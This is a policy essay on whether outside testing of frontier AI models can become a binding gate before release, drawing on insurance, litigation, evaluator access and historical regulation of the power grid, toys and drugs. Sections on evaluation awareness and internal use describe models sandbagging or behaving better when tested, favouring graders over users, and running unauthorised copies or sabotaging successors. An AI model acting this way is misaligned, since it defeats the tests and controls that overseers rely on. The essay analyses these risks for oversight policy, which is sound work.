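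UL tested product samples and published lists of the products that met its standards. An insurer could charge more for a building with unlisted equipment or refuse to cover it, so builders and shops preferred listed products, and manufacturers paid for tests in order to sell to them. Inspectors enforcing local electrical codes also looked for approved equipment, which reinforced this preference. A manufacturer that skipped the test had trouble finding customers, even though it often broke no federal law.

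For AI, the equivalent evidence would be test results and past claims, which an insurer would use to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Many insurers have preferred to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities.

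An exclusion gives nobody a reason to test a model, because the insurer no longer pays when the model fails. Fire insurers in the 1890s did not have this option, because fire was the risk they were selling coverage for. They also had thousands of small, mostly separate fires to learn from. AI insurers have few large claims to study, and a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

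A few specialists are trying something closer to UL's approach. In 2025 Armilla began offering insurance against losses caused by AI tools that don't work as promised. It assesses the tools first, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back the cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose founders cite UL as a model, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and independent audits. These products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI applications. An audit of a customer-service agent might reveal that it grants refunds too easily, but it would not establish whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus.

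No insurer appears to have publicly made a frontier developer's cover depend on outside tests of its models. Private policies could contain such a condition, but it would probably have limited force, because a developer that already expects to bear most of the losses from a disaster doesn't lose much if its insurer withdraws. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. The state laws on frontier AI define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, over three times OpenAI's reported cover.

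No American law requires a developer to have insurance before it releases a model. If one did, developers couldn't release a model that insurers refused to cover, and insurers would have a strong reason to demand tests. But insurers might refuse to cover any frontier model, which would amount to a ban. To avoid that, the law would probably need a cap on liability or a government backstop for the largest losses.

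### How close each comes to a gate

Lawsuits are the closest of the three to a practical gate today, though still not very close. A developer can give up a government contract or go without insurance, but it can't opt out of liability for harm it causes in California. Courts can also order a company to change its conduct, which an ordinary customer can't do.

The strongest argument for purchasing rules is speed, since the Pentagon removed a major supplier within days, while OpenAI's court cases may take years. An agency could also require pre-release testing in its next contract without waiting for Congress. But so far federal buyers have used their power to get models sooner and with fewer restrictions, and a company that relied on their business would have little reason to delay a launch.

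The cases against OpenAI could matter even if they end in settlements. In August 2026 Bonta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children, under which an independent auditor oversees the company's compliance. OpenAI could similarly settle the California suit by agreeing to let outsiders review its models before testing or release. That agreement would bind only OpenAI, but the next plaintiff to sue a competitor could ask why that company had not taken the same precaution.

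## Whether testing can support a decision to block release

Congress, a court or an insurer could make outside review compulsory, but that would not make the tests more accurate. Current tests are good at finding problems that a developer can fix. Using them to block a release is harder, because a company that stands to lose months of sales will contest the result.

### What a ban needs besides a test score

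An official deciding whether to block a model needs a threshold set before the test. Otherwise, if a model completed 62% of a set of hacking tasks, it would be easy to draw the line at 60% for an unpopular company and 65% for a friendly one. The official also needs to know how often the test is wrong. Testers need access that the developer can't narrow when the results look bad, and enough time to repeat a surprising result. The developer needs a way to appeal, which is of little use if the evidence is secret, as it might be with the NSA's classified benchmark.

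Even a threshold fixed in advance can be hard to apply. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, since models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

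METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organisations had seen the private evidence, but they disagreed about how confidently the models could be placed below the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. METR's estimates of a related quantity, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

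With errors this large, a threshold can still be useful if crossing it leads only to closer scrutiny. A law that bans release would have to specify whether developers must prove safety or the government must prove danger. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. With the same results, an official could have blocked those models under the first rule but not the second.

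Reviewers also need more than the developer's own argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". An official who had read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence, and relying on similar evidence for the next model might lead to a wrong one.

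### How many blocked models would be dangerous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of new models are truly over a danger threshold. A test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are over the threshold, and the test catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that are under it. That makes 135 flagged models, of which only 40, or about 30%, are dangerous. In general:

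share of flagged models that are dangerous = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of models that are dangerous, c is the proportion of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the proportion of safe models that it wrongly flags. Even though the test is fairly good, most of the models it flags are safe, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

A rule that automatically blocked every flagged model would therefore be wrong about seven times in ten, blocking 95 safe models for every 40 dangerous ones. It would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model caused more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If a dangerous release cost $1 billion on average and a wrongful block cost $200 million, the ratio would be five, well above that threshold. But the rule would be hard to defend in court or in Congress, because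 any company that claimed its blocked model was safe would probably be right.

A short hold and a second test would make more sense as the response to a flag. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would again flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. About 77% of the models that failed both tests would then be dangerous, which is a much better basis for a longer ban. However, 18 of the original 50 dangerous models would get through instead of 10.

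Nobody knows how often tests of frontier models wrongly classify them as safe or dangerous. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, testers need models they already know to be dangerous, and few exist. They could make substitutes by training a model to conceal an ability and then asking colleagues who don't know about it to test the model. Until someone does this at scale, a regulator would have to set a threshold for blocking release without knowing how many mistakes it would lead to.

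### Models that recognise a test

Two tests are much less useful together if the same thing fools both. One likely cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

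Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave. The same work found that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users have asked for. A developer that trains a model until it scores well on safety tests may therefore get a model that passes them without being safe.

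Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing and verification for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks. On this view, the evidence must be public before anyone can turn it into a standard.

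Evaluation awareness can make the error rates much worse. If it halved the catch rate in the earlier example to 40%, the test would catch 20 of the 50 dangerous models and miss 30, while still raising 95 false alarms. Only about 17% of flagged models would be dangerous. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't help much either, because a model might still notice that they look artificial.

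Capability tests provide better evidence for blocking a model than for declaring it safe, because success is more conclusive than failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, the main remaining question is how closely the exercise resembled a real attack. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back. To investigate a failure, testers can read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, or examine records of its behavior in ordinary use. Both require more access than a finished product gives them.

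### How many reviews would run at once

Suppose five developers each release six covered frontier models a year and the government takes the full 30 days to review each one. That is 30 reviews taking a total of 900 days, so an average of about 2.5 reviews would be running at once.

Three teams could handle the average workload but not the busy periods. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. If both models had gone through a 30-day review just before launch, the reviews would have overlapped for about three weeks. If the other three developers had launched in the same two weeks, five reviews would have overlapped. Because access is capped at 30 days, an overloaded agency would be more likely to do shallower reviews than to queue them and delay launches.

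Some reviews take much more work than others. METR's study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. To finish in 30 days, METR would have needed six or seven people. With 2.5 reviews under way at a time, the government would need about 16 people for work of that depth, and about 32 when five reviews overlapped. METR was answering only one question, so a review covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control might need several such teams. Running an existing benchmark takes far less work.

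The government is close to this pace in number of tests. CAISI did more than 40 evaluations in about 20 months, or roughly two a month, and the example requires two and a half. But NIST did not say how long each evaluation took, and some may have been quick.

Money is a bigger constraint. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds, and the NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people the NSA could assign to AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, 20 times the institute's 2024 funding. A government that wanted to block releases would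 have to spend much more or rely on evaluators whose work depends on the companies.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, where they can follow a model through training and question the people who build it. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

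| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Internal tools, data and staff, but not everything | Its conclusions, without a company veto but with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
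| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

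METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the company cannot veto their conclusions. The terms were weaker for a METR review that appeared on 20 October but began under an older agreement. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked its publication, although the company made no redactions.

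Redaction can still remove most of the evidence a reader would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on missing material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a concern for anyone who thinks the industry is already moving too quickly.

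In late November a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An official reviewer with legal powers could see confidential evidence without publishing it. But a developer appealing a ban would want to know how officials had treated its competitors, and the same secrecy would make that harder to find out.

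OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will give the committee its unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

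Apollo's six staff have four months, but they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to say from coming forward.

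Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It seems fair to conclude, as Mowshowitz does, that OpenAI chose credible evaluators for valuable work but has not kept Altman's promise.

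Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's arrangement is no real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's willingness to publish awkward findings partly addresses the complaint about independence, but not the one about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

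Evaluators could make their findings more useful for a yes-or-no decision by testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's stated safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is examining the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear counterexample would disprove. It would be easier for a regulator to require a company to support that claim than to ask whether its models are "safe". The company would still have to make claims that matter, and someone would need the power to act when one failed.

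### Models used inside the company

A review just before public release comes too late for any danger that arises while a company is training a model or using it internally, as with the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers cannot learn from the finished model.

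An approval requirement for internal use would need a different trigger, since internal use has no launch date to count back from. The law could require review before a model gets access to the internet, or before more than a small team uses it. It could not prohibit all use before review, because testers have to run a model to test it. A workable rule would probably let developers test new models in a sealed environment and require permission to move them out of it.

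Enforcement would also be harder, because outsiders may never learn that a company's engineers have begun using a new model, whereas a product launch is public. Officials would need inspectors on the premises or reliable records of which models were running and what they could access. Companies have shown that they can give outsiders some of this access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks of using them internally. But participation was voluntary, and METR had no power to block the use of any model.

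The workload would grow too, because developers train many versions they never release. If each of the 30 annual releases came with two more internal models that also needed a 30-day review, the government would have 90 reviews a year, with more than seven under way at any time. Delaying a model that engineers rely on would also slow the company's research, including its safety research.

One alternative to approving each model is to limit how fast AI can improve itself. In early December 2026, according to White, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that people stay involved. A speed limit fits the danger better than a gate at release. But regulators would have to measure the speed, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate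 even after eleven weeks inside the company. A developer accused of exceeding a limit of twice the old rate could find a reasonable analysis that put its speed well below that.

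## Electricity, toys and medicines, where voluntary standards became mandatory

Congress could make AI testing compulsory even though the tests are imperfect. It has made voluntary standards binding for electricity, toys and medicines. Each law followed a disaster or scandal, which is one reason people expect an AI disaster to produce a licensing system, but only the medicines law created one. Power companies must follow operating rules but don't need permission each time they act, and toy makers need a passing laboratory test, not an official's approval.

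### The electricity grid

Neighbouring power companies share transmission lines, so one company's mistake can cut off another's customers. In November 1965 a blackout left 30 million people in eight north-eastern states and Ontario without power, some for 13 hours. The industry set up the National Electric Reliability Council in June 1968, according to Power Magazine's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?* The council, now called NERC, wrote criteria for running the grid safely.

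Power companies followed the criteria because of peer pressure and self-interest, and the council could not fine those that didn't. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace how the industry lost confidence in this arrangement. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees the system. Power companies began to compete in the 1990s, and in 1997 a panel advising the council recommended mandatory rules. An Energy Department task force agreed that a more competitive market needed enforceable rules.

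The council spent about a year redesigning itself as a body that could enforce standards under federal oversight, much as stock exchanges police their members. In February 1999 its board approved a draft law. Private utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and large electricity customers all supported it. Several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003 another blackout hit eight states and Ontario, affecting up to 50 million people and costing about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the companies could have prevented it, and its first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties.

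Congress still took two years to act, partly because the reliability provisions were in a large energy bill that members disagreed about for other reasons. Meanwhile, NERC turned its policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005, twenty months after the worst blackout in North American history. Compliance was still voluntary, but NERC expected it "as a matter of good utility practice".

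The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005. It lets a private organisation write and enforce the standards, but they become binding only when FERC approves them. FERC chose NERC for the job in 2006. NERC proposed 107 standards, FERC approved 83 of them, and enforcement began on 18 June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. A violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

Most of the old system survived. First and Faugust report that Congress enacted the industry's text "almost verbatim". FERC wanted to extend the rules to more power lines, but after critics said this would burden hundreds of small operators, it kept NERC's own definition of which lines were covered for an initial period. The big changes were the fines and FERC's power to reject a standard or order NERC to write a new one.

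### Toys

The toy standard, F963, comes from ASTM International, a private organisation in which manufacturers, laboratories, consumer groups and officials write technical standards. It covers hazards such as small parts and toxic metals. Before 2009 the standard was voluntary, except where it repeated binding federal rules. Companies did not have to report whether they followed it, so it is hard to say how many did.

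In June 2007 the toy company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends trains and accessories because of lead paint, which can damage a child's brain. In August Mattel recalled about the same number of Fisher-Price toys worldwide for the same reason. The recall notices listed no injuries, but parents could not tell which toys were safe.

Federal law had banned lead paint on toys since 1978, so the recalls were evidence that companies were breaking a mandatory rule. They were little evidence of whether F963 was a good standard. The checking had failed, because toy makers had relied on suppliers in China who used the wrong paint and nobody was required to test the finished toys independently.

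In September 2007 the toy industry's trade association asked the government to require testing. Companies that sold safe toys had also lost customers' trust, and a law would make their competitors pay for tests too. President George W. Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 14 August 2008, about a year after Mattel's recall. ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys* says the bill had strong bipartisan support after nearly a year of hearings.

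The act made the 2007 edition of F963 binding from February 2009. It also required toy makers, before selling their toys, to have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had accepted and to certify that the toys complied. The commission postponed this requirement while it worked out the details. The requirement eventually applied to toys made after 31 December 2011, more than four years after the recalls. The act raised the maximum civil penalty to $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations.

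According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Toy Safety*, Congress kept nearly all of the standard, leaving out only sections that repeated existing federal rules, such as those on flammability. ASTM also kept most of the control over later editions. When ASTM revises F963, the commission has 90 days to object that the change does not improve safety. If it doesn't object, the new edition becomes law 180 days after ASTM's notice. The 2023 edition became mandatory this way, according to the commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). The commission can also write rules to fill gaps, as it did for neck floats, which F963 did not specifically cover.

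Toys therefore have to pass a test before they are sold, but no official examines each one. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and can use its own if the commission is satisfied that managers cannot influence the results. A similar system for AI would need someone to decide which evaluators were competent and independent. It would also need tests as reliable as measuring the lead in paint, and AI evaluators don't have such tests for most of the dangers they study.

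### Medicines and the limits of a voluntary review

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, began reviewing medicines in 1905 through its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, whose members included the government's chief chemist, Harvey Wiley. Simmons (1905) explained in *Letter from Chicago* that the council would decide which products could advertise in the AMA's journal and would list approved ones in a book for doctors. A federal law passed the following year prohibited mislabelled and adulterated drugs, but did not require new drugs to be tested for safety.

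The council's rules required a manufacturer to disclose what its product contained and how to verify the contents, avoid exaggerated claims, and offer a drug with some promise of working. *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919) reports that acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the council reviewed the evidence again. Before rejecting a product, the council told the manufacturer about any objections so the company could fix them.

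This was an attempt to create a practical gate, because a company that failed the review lost access to an important group of customers. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) complained that the AMA seemed to be planning a boycott of manufacturers that refused to conform. But the AMA controlled only its own publications. It asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for products the council had not approved, and *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) replied that independent journals had no reason to obey.

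Only some manufacturers submitted their products to the council. Puckner, its secretary, admitted that the others could overwhelm its criticism. The council published a critical report once, while a company could repeat its advertisements indefinitely and send salesmen to doctors' offices. After 1924 the AMA also depended increasingly on drug advertising, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, so its reviewers were judging companies that helped fund the AMA.

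In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Tennessee, showed how little protection this gave. Doctors had been safely using sulfanilamide tablets and powder to treat infections. After a salesman reported demand for a liquid, the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

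More than 100 people in 15 states died that September and October, many of them children with sore throats. Estimates vary slightly, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) counts 105. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison after doctors reported deaths, so the voluntary reviewers were able to find the problem, but they had no power to make Massengill consult them before selling the drug.

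The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work on the recall, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the drug only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis to seize it.

### From a waiting period to a licence

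A bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress since June 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, described five years of resistance from manufacturers and publishers (Cavers). The drafters had not proposed a broad licensing system. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted one, and he doubted that officials could yet solve the scientific problems of running one. He also thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if an earlier version of the bill had been law.

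The deaths led that bill's main sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, to introduce a separate measure that would have barred companies from selling a new drug until officials found that it was "not unsafe for use". Congress instead added a section on new drugs to the main bill, with a weaker mechanism. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, and the section on new drugs took effect at once.

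Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (U.S. Congress, 1938), a company had to file an application with its safety tests, the drug's ingredients and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials postponed or refused it. A company that filed on 1 March and heard nothing could start selling on 30 April. Officials could postpone that date until 28 August at the latest, 180 days after filing, and then had to refuse the application or let the drug go on sale.

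The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency, calls this "pre-market approval", which slightly overstates the rule, because a drug could reach the market without anyone approving it. But companies had to do more than wait. They had to supply evidence of safety, because officials could refuse an application if they had too little information to judge whether the drug was safe. Selling a drug without an effective application could mean a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or fraud.

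Congress wrote little of the AMA's system directly into the law. Like the AMA's council, officials asked what was in a drug and what evidence supported it, but they applied their own criteria and could keep the drug off the market. The AMA kept reviewing drugs until 1955. Congress did rely on another private standard, the United States Pharmacopoeia, for the strength and purity of many established drugs.

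The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe. In September 1960, an American company had applied to the FDA to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which kept the 60 days from running out. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after the drug's dangers had become clear.

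The waiting period had worked, but it depended on a reviewer objecting each time. It also had a large gap. According to *Orphans in the Market*, companies could freely send an experimental drug to qualified investigators as long as they labelled it as such. The company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors this way, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. AI has a similar gap, because partners can receive a powerful model well before its public release.

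Senator Estes Kefauver's bill, which was largely about drug prices, lacked support until the thalidomide disaster, and it lost most of its measures on price competition before it passed. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), which became law on 10 October, prohibited the sale of a new drug without "an approval" of its application. The 1938 act had required only that the application be "effective".

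That small change in wording reversed the effect of the FDA failing to respond. In the earlier example, a company that filed on 1 March and had heard nothing by 28 August still could not sell its drug. The FDA was supposed to approve the drug or offer a hearing within 180 days, but missing the deadline did not put the drug on the market. An overworked agency would now hold drugs back instead of letting them through, as it would have under the old rule.

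The amendments also required substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and let officials demand animal test results before a company tried a drug on people. Under a transition clause reproduced by the FDA, a drug whose application was already in effect counted as approved, although the agency could later withdraw approval if there was no good evidence that the drug worked. Congress would need a similar clause if it licensed AI models, because dozens would already be in use.

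### Whether disaster produces law

| Law | Event before it | Time from event to enforcement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Act of 2005 | Blackout of August 2003 | 3 years and 10 months | $1 million per violation per day |
| Toy provisions of the 2008 act | Lead-paint recalls of summer 2007 | About 18 months for the standard, over 4 years for outside tests | $100,000 per violation, up to $15 million for a related series |
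| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Elixir deaths of autumn 1937 | About 8 months | $1,000 and a year in prison, or more for repeat offences and fraud |
| Drug Amendments of 1962 | Thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany in November 1961 | About 11 months | As in 1938 |

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, and the table fits that pattern. But earlier grid disasters didn't lead to binding rules. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council. A big blackout in the western states in 1996 was followed by a regional compliance programme, and Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11* dates the mandatory regime only from the Energy Policy Act. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout found its causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier ones,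 according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

By 2003, the industry had done much more of the preparation. It had a set of written standards, an organisation ready to enforce them, and a legislative text that most of its trade groups supported. These were not enough on their own, since all of them had existed, at least in outline, in 1999, when Congress failed to pass the text. Congress passed nearly the same text after the blackout, so mandatory grid standards probably required both the preparation and the blackout.

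Industry support helped with electricity and toys, but the drug laws passed without much of it. Cavers thought manufacturers held back from killing the 1938 bill outright because they feared losing their customers' trust. Harm from other drugs had not been enough to get the bill passed. The FDA's commissioner pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a drug sold a few years earlier, was still causing deaths and blindness. By the time of the elixir deaths, though, both houses had passed versions of the bill in earlier sessions, and the FDA had inspectors across the country who could enforce it.

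A bill that is ready when disaster strikes can become law even if it is a poor match for the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the best-known part of the 1962 amendments is the requirement to show that drugs work. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a fair warning about mandating a test that misses the danger, but a weak argument against the 1938 law, because a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly.

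If an AI disaster happened soon, Congress would probably start from a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't make developers wait for approval. But Congress could add an approval requirement with a single amendment, and the events of 1937 and 1938 suggest that it might. The drafters of the drug bill had left out advance review of new drugs, and Congress added it within months.

AI is less prepared for mandatory standards than the grid was in 2003. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the federal framework is secret, so Congress has no shared public standard that it could make binding. CAISI has relevant expertise but no power to punish anyone. Several leading companies want federal rules, which is an advantage over the drug bill in the 1930s, but they disagree about what the rules should require.

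These cases are also a biased sample, because each one ended in a binding law. Suppose 50 industries suffer a disaster and ten get binding rules. Someone who studied only those ten would find a disaster before every law and might conclude that disasters reliably produce laws, even though 40 of the 50 disasters produced none. The blackouts of 1965 and 1996 correct for this a little, but the electricity industry also eventually got a binding law. Estimating the chances for AI also requires looking at areas where standards stayed largely voluntary, such as the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft.

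## Biotechnology, spaceflight and driverless cars, where federal rules stayed largely voluntary

The federal government has left the safety of some new technologies largely to the companies that develop them. Genetically modified food, gene-splicing research, commercial spaceflight and driverless cars all worried people when they were new. Officials or members of Congress considered stricter rules for each, but mostly did not adopt them. Some companies nevertheless treat a voluntary review as compulsory, and in other cases a state or a large customer does the checking that the federal government does not.

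### Genetically modified food

Genetic engineering lets plant breeders put a gene from almost any organism into a crop. In 1992 the FDA decided that the resulting foods did not need a new approval system. It presumed that transferred genetic material was safe, let developers decide when their products were ready to sell, and asked them to consult the agency first. This fitted a 1986 White House policy that told agencies to rely on existing laws and avoid holding back a young industry. Pelletier (2005) criticised the decision because the FDA knew that genetic engineering might change a food in unintended ways, but could not identify ways to screen for unexpected allergens and poisons.

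In a consultation, the developer and the FDA discuss what safety data the agency will need, and the developer later submits a summary of its results. The process generally took 18 months to three years, according to *Genetically Modified Foods*, a 2002 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It ends with a letter in which the FDA states that it has no further questions. In the letter, the FDA also reminds the developer that the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety (FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*). The letter is not an approval, and a developer can lawfully sell a safe food without it.

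Almost all developers of genetically modified foods consult the FDA before selling them, although consultation is voluntary. The FDA finished its first consultation in 1994, on a tomato that softened slowly. By January 2001 it had completed more than 45, and it believed that every developer with a modified food on the American market had consulted it first, according to the FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001). But the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reported that Monsanto might have inadvertently sold a modified canola without consulting (CSPI's *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA*). A spokeswoman for the Grocery Manufacturers of America, a trade group, said that every biotech company treated the process as mandatory.

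Consultation is voluntary, but one reason to do it is that the food laws apply either way. A company needs FDA approval to sell a food that contains a new additive, and an inserted gene can make a plant produce a substance that counts as one. The developer first decides for itself whether its crop does this. If it wrongly decides that the crop does not, the food it sells is adulterated, and the FDA can seize the product, ask a court for an injunction or seek criminal charges. Eighteen months of consultation is slow, but it is a fairly safe way to find out whether the agency disagrees with the developer.

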